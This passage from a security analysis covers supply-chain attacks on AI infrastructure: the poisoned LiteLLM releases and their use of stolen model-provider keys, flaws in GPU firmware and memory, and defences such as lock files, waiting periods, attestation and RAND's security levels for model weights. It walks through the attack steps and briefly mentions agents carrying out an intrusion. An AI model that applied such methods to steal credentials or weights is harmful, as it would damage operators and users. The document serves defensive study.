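A release still needed approval, normally from the account tied to the office laptop. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish fixes more often. Any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it, and the attacker had the tokens to act as two engineers. The old rule might have stopped the release, though an attacker with an owner's rights might also have found a way around it.

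Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the matching Docker images followed seven minutes later. The attacker then deleted the pipeline's logs.

During the investigation, LiteLLM suspected that the tokens had leaked through its gateway's logs, and several news reports repeated this. The company later replaced that explanation with the one about the master key.

TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* explains that the attacker added startup files to the LiteLLM package without changing LiteLLM's own code. The malware therefore ran whenever Python started, even if an administrator started it only to check the machine for infection. Help Net Security reports that the malware looked for the sign-in files of AI programming tools such as Claude and Codex, as well as the usual cloud and developer credentials. It also tried to copy the keys and model settings stored in LiteLLM gateways.

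Researchers at Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines. The attacker checked whether the credentials gave access to the AI models that Amazon rents out. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking.

Detection was much faster than in March. Security companies noticed the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, and the first report in LiteLLM's timeline came 27 minutes after publication. PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes after that report, compared with 72 minutes in March.

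| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Publishing credentials within reach of an unpinned scanner | A leaked master key that nobody revoked |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | The official release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Affected for 2 hours 34 minutes |

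### What the October signature proved

LiteLLM acknowledges in its summary that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Trusted publishing worked as designed, since it verifies that an upload comes from the registered workflow, and this one did.

The build record for the Docker image also accurately named the lookalike repository as the source. A program would have rejected the image if it compared this name exactly with the expected one, but not if it checked only for a valid signature from LiteLLM. A person reading the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

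Even an exact comparison works only if the expected repository is clean. The attacker had owner rights to LiteLLM's repositories and could probably have put the malicious code in the real one. The provenance record would then have shown the correct pipeline and source, but the package would still have stolen credentials. Because provenance shows only where a package came from, someone still has to examine the source code to find out whether it is malicious.

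The malware in LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was in the published package but not in the official source, so a reviewer could find it only by opening the package or comparing it with that source. Similarly, GPU attestation cannot detect flaws in firmware that NVIDIA has approved.

Although the attacker had deleted the pipeline's logs, the provenance record still showed where the code came from. The pipeline's strict publishing process also made the attack harder. In March, one stolen token was enough to publish, but in October the attacker needed the master key, several GitHub tokens and a temporarily relaxed approval rule.

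### The case for calling these ordinary failures

Very little in these attacks depended on machine learning. Trivy scans all kinds of software, and any project that ran it where it could access the project's publishing token could have had the token stolen in the same way. Cory Michal, head of security at AppOmni, told ITPro that the March attack was a software supply-chain compromise, not an abuse of a model's behaviour.

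Conventional software projects also leak secrets. In 2024, researchers at the security company JFrog found a PyPI administrator's GitHub token in a public container image. The token could have let an attacker alter the Python language, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Token Leak Exposes Python's Core Repositories to Potential Attacks* (2024). It had existed for more than a year. PyPI's administrators revoked it and found no sign of misuse, but their security logs went back only 90 days.

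Attackers have also compromised conventional software on a larger scale. In the xz attack, discovered in March 2024, a contributor to a small compression project spent years earning its maintainers' trust, then hid a back door in the software that could have given intruders access to many Linux servers. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 180 npm packages by stealing their developers' credentials.

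TeamPCP later copied the worm. On 11 May 2026, its version put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, which programs use to access the French company Mistral's models. The group seems to have attacked whichever packages it could reach with stolen credentials, since an attacker interested mainly in AI would be unlikely to choose that mixture. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Help Net Security that TeamPCP's members were "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use other people's techniques.

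Most of the 2026 cases are also indirect evidence about training. LiteLLM and mistralai give programs access to finished models, whereas torchtriton and Ultralytics are parts of training software. A training machine can still have LiteLLM installed, for example as a dependency of an agent framework.

### What is particular to machine learning

According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, a gateway such as LiteLLM can hold keys for more than 100 model providers, and Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments in its data. An attacker who takes over a gateway may get all of its keys at once.

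Many operators protect gateways poorly despite the value of what they hold. In February 2026, Wiz checked 3,074 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that 294 (9.6 per cent) accepted the default master key, which would let an attacker in without poisoning a package.

Other software also has access to many credentials. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, thinks TeamPCP chose both security scanners and an AI gateway because they run where there are many secrets to steal. The main difference is that a thief can use a gateway's keys immediately to run expensive models, without first finding a way to turn stolen data into money.

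GPUs make clusters attractive to attackers. The ShadowRay attackers could profit even from a cluster that held no secrets, because they could mine cryptocurrency on its processors. An ordinary web server is worth much less to a miner. The cluster's owner loses valuable computing time and also has to pay for the cleanup.

One step in the October attack was unusual because it involved AI agents. LiteLLM had put the owner's token on its agent platform so that agents could propose code changes. Companies that let agents work on their code will have more such tokens to protect, although conventional automation also needs tokens and giving them too many rights is an old mistake. Agents can also carry out attacks, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

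Ordinary failures therefore explain well how the attackers got in, but calling them ordinary understates what the attackers could gain. The published cases don't show whether attackers compromise machine learning packages more often than others, because most come from one campaign and one project. Answering that would require counting compromises among comparable machine learning and other packages.

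### Whether attackers have used GPU firmware

No publicly confirmed attack appears to have exploited or altered GPU firmware. The closest confirmed case is the login flaw in AMI's BMC firmware that CISA lists as exploited. That flaw affects the server board, not the GPU.

This lack of reports would be stronger evidence if operators could readily detect such an attack. LiteLLM's malware was in a public package that anyone could open, and dozens of companies scan such packages commercially. Security software on a server, however, runs in the operating system and can't monitor the GSP. Attestation can reveal that a GPU has loaded the wrong firmware, but many operators don't use it. It also might not reveal an attacker who exploited a flaw in approved firmware after the GPU had started, because the measurements of the loaded code could stay the same.

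Whether the public hears of attacks on GPU firmware depends heavily on how often victims detect and report them. If ten such attacks had taken place, and each victim independently had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the attack, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If each victim had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate of detection and reporting for GPU firmware attacks, but it is probably closer to 5 per cent than to 50.

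A better reason to think that firmware attacks are rare is that attackers have had easier options. A leaked key and a relaxed approval rule were enough to put malware into a package that people install millions of times a week. A criminal who wants cloud credentials does not need to spend months studying closed firmware. This argument is weaker for a state that wants to stay hidden in one cluster, because malicious firmware might survive after the victim revokes stolen tokens and reinstalls infected servers.

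## Hardening measures, their cost and their adoption

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM used familiar techniques, and software developers have used most of the defences against them for years, including lock files, private package mirrors and isolated builds. GPU servers also need protection for their firmware and memory, which tends to cost more because the operator has to take expensive hardware out of use or accept slower calculations.

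### Controlling which packages a machine installs

A lock file can record the version of every package and a hash of every file in an environment. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the lock file. The developer has to list every transitive dependency and regenerate the lock file after each update.

Pinning a dependency by hash is safer than pinning it by version number because one release on PyPI can contain several files, such as builds for different operating systems. Until recently, the publisher could add more files to a release at any time. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to a release that was years old. Installers select a file built for the user's system over a generic one, so even users who had pinned that release by version number might have received the malicious file.

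PyPI closed this route in July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Its administrators say they know of no attack that used it, and the only explanation they can see is that attackers hadn't noticed the opportunity (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

Python developers began discussing the rule in January 2024, but the idea stalled because some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. It returned after the LiteLLM attack in March 2026. PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The Python forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* includes a broader count of 1,295 projects that had added any kind of file that late in about a year. Such projects now have to publish a new version instead. Maintainers in the thread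 complained that the rule broke their tests on TestPyPI, a practice copy of the index.

The rule doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a new release, as both LiteLLM attackers did. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because an installer cannot check whether a release still accepts files.

A waiting period protects against malicious new releases by making the installer ignore any version younger than a minimum age the developer sets. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in less than three hours on both occasions, so a one-day wait would have protected people who installed from PyPI. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*.

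An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a package index. The company's machines install packages only from the mirror, so security staff can decide in one place which versions are available. A mirror with only approved packages would have prevented the torchtriton attack, because the attacker's package would not have been on it. But someone has to run the mirror and review requests, and researchers have to wait for approval. A mirror that copies everything from PyPI automatically avoids this work but provides little protection. It may keep a malicious version after PyPI has removed it.

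### Building software and containing an attack

In an isolated build, each step runs in a separate environment with only the credentials it needs. This would have kept LiteLLM's publishing token away from the compromised scanner in March. The main drawback is the work of dividing up an existing pipeline.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then rebuild a package and compare the result with the published version. Developers have to remove small differences such as timestamps and record the version of every tool. This is laborious for packages like PyTorch, which contain large compiled libraries for several generations of GPU. Reproducible builds could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM release in October, but only if someone had compared it with the official source before users installed it.

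Restricting outbound traffic limits the harm malware can do once it gets in. The operator lists the destinations a machine may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest. The LiteLLM malware could still have collected passwords behind such a firewall, but it could not have sent them directly to the attackers' server. Training machines need few outside connections, so their list can be short, but developers' laptops are harder to restrict. Attackers can still send stolen data through a permitted service, such as a code-hosting site.

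A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including those inside other packages. It doesn't block attacks, but after one it lets administrators search for the affected version instead of examining each machine. This would help organisations that have LiteLLM only because another product contains it. A bill of materials usually misses copied code, so it would not have revealed the spread of ShadowMQ.

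With model signing, the publisher hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. Users can then check who published the model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the weights are harmless. Signing complements safetensors, which doesn't identify a file's publisher.

Publishers also have to protect their signing keys. In May 2026, malware from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages, infected the devices of two OpenAI employees who had access to code repositories containing certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no misuse of the certificates, but the company replaced them as a precaution. Everyone who used its Mac apps had to install an update within about a month.

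### Protecting firmware and GPU memory

An operator can put BMCs on a separate network that only administrators can reach. This would have blocked internet attacks on AMI's login flaws. The separate network requires extra equipment or careful configuration, and administrators have to log in through an additional machine. It should also stop BMCs from contacting each other, so an intruder in one cannot easily move to the rest. These measures don't prevent an attack from the server the BMC manages, so a provider that rents out whole servers also has to restrict the connection between each server and its BMC.

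Before reassigning a server, a provider can check whether the previous customer changed its firmware. The provider first needs an inventory of the correct version and hash for the BMC, start-up firmware, GPUs and network cards. When a customer leaves, the provider measures each component again and restores any that don't match the inventory. The measurement should come from a separate security chip where possible, because a compromised BMC can report false information about its own firmware.

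The cost of these checks is mainly lost rental time. If a server's eight GPUs rent for $2 an hour each, half an hour of checks costs $8. This is negligible after a month-long rental but half the income from a one-hour rental.

Driver and firmware updates cost more on a large training cluster, because one job may use every machine. At $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 10,000 GPUs for an hour costs $20,000, plus the cost of redoing any work since the job last saved its progress. Updates can also introduce faults, as when NVIDIA's fix for its HGX boards made GPUs disappear in Protected PCIe mode. Operators therefore have good reason to test an update on a few machines first, though these costs and risks are a much weaker reason to leave a known container-escape vulnerability unpatched for months.

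ECC would have stopped every Rowhammer attack on GPUs published before GPUThor, but it slowed the cards Lin and colleagues measured by 3 to 10 per cent. The IOMMU can also reduce performance or interfere with direct transfers between devices. NVIDIA's CUDA programming guide has told people who run Linux directly on a server to turn the IOMMU off if their GPUs copy data to each other over PCIe. Following this advice removes the barrier that stopped GeForge and GDDRHammer from taking over the host.

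Confidential computing adds delay because the CPU and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured this delay on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in 2024. Most language model queries slowed by less than 7 per cent, and large models processing long texts hardly slowed, because the GPU still calculates at nearly full speed. The researchers did not test training, in which machines exchange much more data.

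### Which failures each measure addresses

The table considers each measure on its own and assumes that the operator had set it up correctly before the attack.

| Measure | Would have stopped | Would have limited | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Both LiteLLM attacks, for users who did not update during them | torchtriton, because users of nightly builds update often | SGLang's flaws in the locked version |
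| Three-day waiting period | Both LiteLLM attacks through PyPI | torchtriton, which was a risk for about five days | The xz back door, which went unnoticed for weeks |
| Mirror with approved packages | torchtriton | The LiteLLM attacks, depending on how soon staff approved new versions | Unknown flaws in approved packages |
| Isolated build steps | The theft of LiteLLM's publishing token in March | Damage from the Ultralytics breach | The October attack through LiteLLM's official pipeline |
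| Reproducible builds | None | Ultralytics and both LiteLLM attacks, if someone compared the files with the source | Malicious code in the official source |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Direct transfer of stolen passwords to LiteLLM's attackers | Cryptocurrency mining in the ShadowRay campaigns | The spread of malware inside a cluster |
| Software bill of materials | None | The time needed to find hidden copies of LiteLLM | Copied code in ShadowMQ |
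| Model signing | Changes to signed models through Hugging Face's conversion service | Confusion about who published a model | Harmful weights from the genuine publisher |
| Isolated BMC network | Internet attacks on AMI's login flaws | Movement from one BMC to another | Attacks on a BMC from its own server |
| Firmware checks between tenants | None | Tampering that survives a reinstallation | Flaws in genuine firmware |
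| Prompt updates | Known container escapes at GPU providers | Attacks that begin soon after a fix appears | SGLang's flaws that had no patch |
| ECC | GPUHammer, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach | GPUThor | Container escapes |
| IOMMU | Control of the host by GeForge and GDDRHammer | GPUThor, by blocking one of its two versions | GPUBreach |
| Confidential computing | GPUHammer, by giving one customer the whole GPU | Spying by the host's administrator, apart from metadata | TEE.fail and the NEAR AI breach |

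The cheapest measures would have prevented most of the harm from the real attacks on packages. Confidential computing and ECC mostly address attacks that only researchers are known to have carried out. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably begin with hashes, a waiting period and separate credentials, unless it expects an attack by a state or rents GPUs from a provider it doesn't trust.

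The table omits provenance checks because the LiteLLM attack in October had already shown their limits. The TanStack attack showed the same limits. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* points out that the malicious packages had valid signatures and provenance because the attacker exploited a mistake in the project's release pipeline. A waiting period would have worked better, since it doesn't depend on who published a package.

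### When a waiting period delays a patch

A waiting period also delays good releases. Suppose the maintainers of a serving engine fix a flaw that lets anyone on the network run code. An operator's servers stay vulnerable throughout a seven-day wait, while attackers can read the fix and work out how to exploit the flaw. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US standards institute NIST, reports that attackers have become much faster at this since 2018.

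Publishers face the same conflict. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule shortly before the October attack to get fixes out faster.

Dependabot's three-day wait doesn't apply to security updates, Slashdot reports. This is a sensible compromise, but a fix skips the wait only if someone has recorded the flaw in a vulnerability database, so fixes that maintainers release without announcement can still be delayed. An attacker might also try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone should still examine updates that skip the wait.

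A three-day wait would make little difference to many projects, since half of the security updates in Liu and colleagues' sample took at least 11 days. The wait matters more to an operator who patches public servers within hours. Such an operator could use a long wait for training machines without internet access and a short one for exposed services.

Another objection is that if everyone waits, malware may stay hidden until the waiting period ends. If all users had waited in March, the crash that revealed the LiteLLM malware would not have happened on the first day. In October, however, security companies noticed the malicious release within minutes. Waiting therefore works well as long as someone scans new packages before most users install them.

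### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for hardware and software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Checking a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keeping weights only on servers, reviewing suppliers' security |
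| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An inventory of all software, very little outside code with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state agencies | Confidential computing, provenance for all software, source-code audits of hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies | Completely isolated networks, mathematical verification of key hardware |

The levels are based largely on interviews with 32 experts, not on tests of working systems. The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Confidential computing had overwhelming support as a next step, although RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

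Two of the SL4 requirements are very difficult to meet with the current machine learning stack. One is that all software satisfy Level 3 of SLSA, an industry standard for secure builds. Level 3 requires a protected build system to produce a signed record of each package's origin that the build itself cannot forge. An environment with hundreds of open-source packages will probably include some that don't qualify, which the developer would have to rebuild or remove.

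The other requirement is a source-code audit of all hardware. Money alone would not be enough to reach SL4, because a developer can't audit NVIDIA's closed firmware unless NVIDIA provides access. The developer could rely on a private review, or on a short report from the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme if one became available for its GPUs.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how behind models. It describes 44 ways to steal this knowledge and proposes another five levels of protection. Such knowledge is harder to contain than weights, because an employee can pass on an important idea in a short conversation.

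### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026, it published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

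The draft keeps weights in separate enclaves on a network with no outside connection. GPUs in an enclave may run only signed code that has passed testing. Hardware also limits how quickly data can leave, so an intruder would need a long time to copy a large model. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days. That rate still allows roughly 17,000 words of text a second, enough for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. The limit does not protect a password, which would get out in a fraction of a second.

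Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits very effective and easy to live with, while others thought they were useless and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. The draft standard requires larger transfers to be made on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

Under the draft, buyers would also test a sample of accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, none of which requires the source code. They would catch a broken protection, but probably not a flaw that appears only under unusual conditions.

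Current hardware does not fully meet the Security Level 5 (SL5) standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment, which the TEE.fail attack targeted. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to control their own memory and to resist physical tampering. Developers would have to persuade chip makers years in advance to include these features. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national US programme to reach SL5.

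### Industry proposals and government rules

OpenAI asked for some of the same hardware features in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024). The first of its six proposals is trusted computing for accelerators. GPUs would prove that they are genuine, and weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. Developers could also encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a stolen copy would be useless on any other machine. The H100 and its successors provide some of this. OpenAI warned that confidential computing on CPUs had suffered from vulnerabilities and that GPU versions would probably have some too.

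The other proposals cover isolation between networks and tenants, physical security, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in defence, and continued research. They are a research agenda, and the post includes no timeline for applying them to OpenAI's own systems.

US government guidance has begun to cover hardware and firmware security. In a draft, Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. They also warn about BMC flaws, Rowhammer and GPU memory that still holds a previous customer's data. They recommend confidential computing and a hardware root of trust that checks firmware before it runs. But the recommendations are general and voluntary for private companies. The draft sets no deadlines for driver updates and does not require specific ECC settings. Guo and Tomlinson also note that AI data centres lack established security standards.

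More detailed standards are being developed. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a wider framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends building on existing standards in the meantime. It notes that ordinary monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that operators may hesitate to shut down a compromised machine because its computing time is valuable.

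The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. It covers data, models, software and hardware, and is not legally binding.

A few binding rules apply to parts of the stack, though they are not specific to AI. In June 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to take any management interface exposed to the internet offline or put it behind strict access controls within 14 days of discovering it. The order covers BMCs, but not those of private AI companies.

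The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must provide security updates and prepare a software bill of materials covering at least direct dependencies. They don't have to publish it, so customers may not learn what a GPU's firmware contains. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, while most other duties start in December 2027. Volunteers who maintain free packages outside any business are largely exempt, so the act places few direct duties on many of the projects that machine learning depends on.

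### What developers say they do

Developers describe their security mostly in general terms. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* says the company focuses on securing its software and hardware supply chains. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* gives more detail from an account OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI said it restricted outbound traffic, required several people to approve access to unreleased weights and limited access to its release pipelines. It kept some of its detection methods secret.

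Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models. They included early limits on outbound bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The company did not publish the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

OpenAI's report on the TanStack attack is the most informative disclosure because it describes a measure the company was still introducing. After an earlier supply-chain attack, OpenAI had begun to set a minimum age for packages that its devices could install. The two infected devices did not yet have this setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, but OpenAI found no sign that they reached customer data or production systems. OpenAI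 does not say how many other devices had the setting.

Companies already use confidential computing commercially to answer queries. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run such systems. These companies may not use confidential computing to train models.

Some evidence suggests that developers have been slow to adopt measures against the highest risks. RAND listed urgent steps in 2024, including keeping weights on a small number of controlled systems, and found that leading developers had not fully implemented them. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fall short of SL2. She gave only a personal estimate of the industry's security, which she said was "not publicly stated anywhere".

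### What outsiders have measured

Outside measurements are more reliable than policy statements, but they mostly cover cloud providers and careless operators, not the leading developers' training clusters.

Many operators neglect basic precautions. Moore's scans found BMCs exposed to the internet, and Wiz found LiteLLM gateways that still used the default master key. Some GPU providers had left a known container-escape vulnerability unpatched, and others had ECC turned off by default.

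Pinning seems to be more widely adopted. PyPI's estimate from the March attack suggests that at least half of LiteLLM installs used an older version. Some users may have pinned LiteLLM deliberately, while others may have had an older version because another package required it. The estimate also doesn't show how many users checked hashes.

These measurements can't be combined into a single adoption rate. A scan counts only machines reachable from the internet, so it misses every operator that has properly isolated its machines. The exposed BMCs also belong to all kinds of organisations, and nobody has shown how many of these BMCs manage GPU servers.

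None of these statements or measurements gives the share of data-centre GPUs that run with a strict IOMMU, the number of providers that verify firmware between customers, or the usual delay before a training cluster receives a firmware fix. Providers could supply much of this information from their own records, because they need to know which driver and firmware versions their servers run. A customer who rents a large cluster could ask for a contract that includes these figures and the right to check them on a sample of machines.
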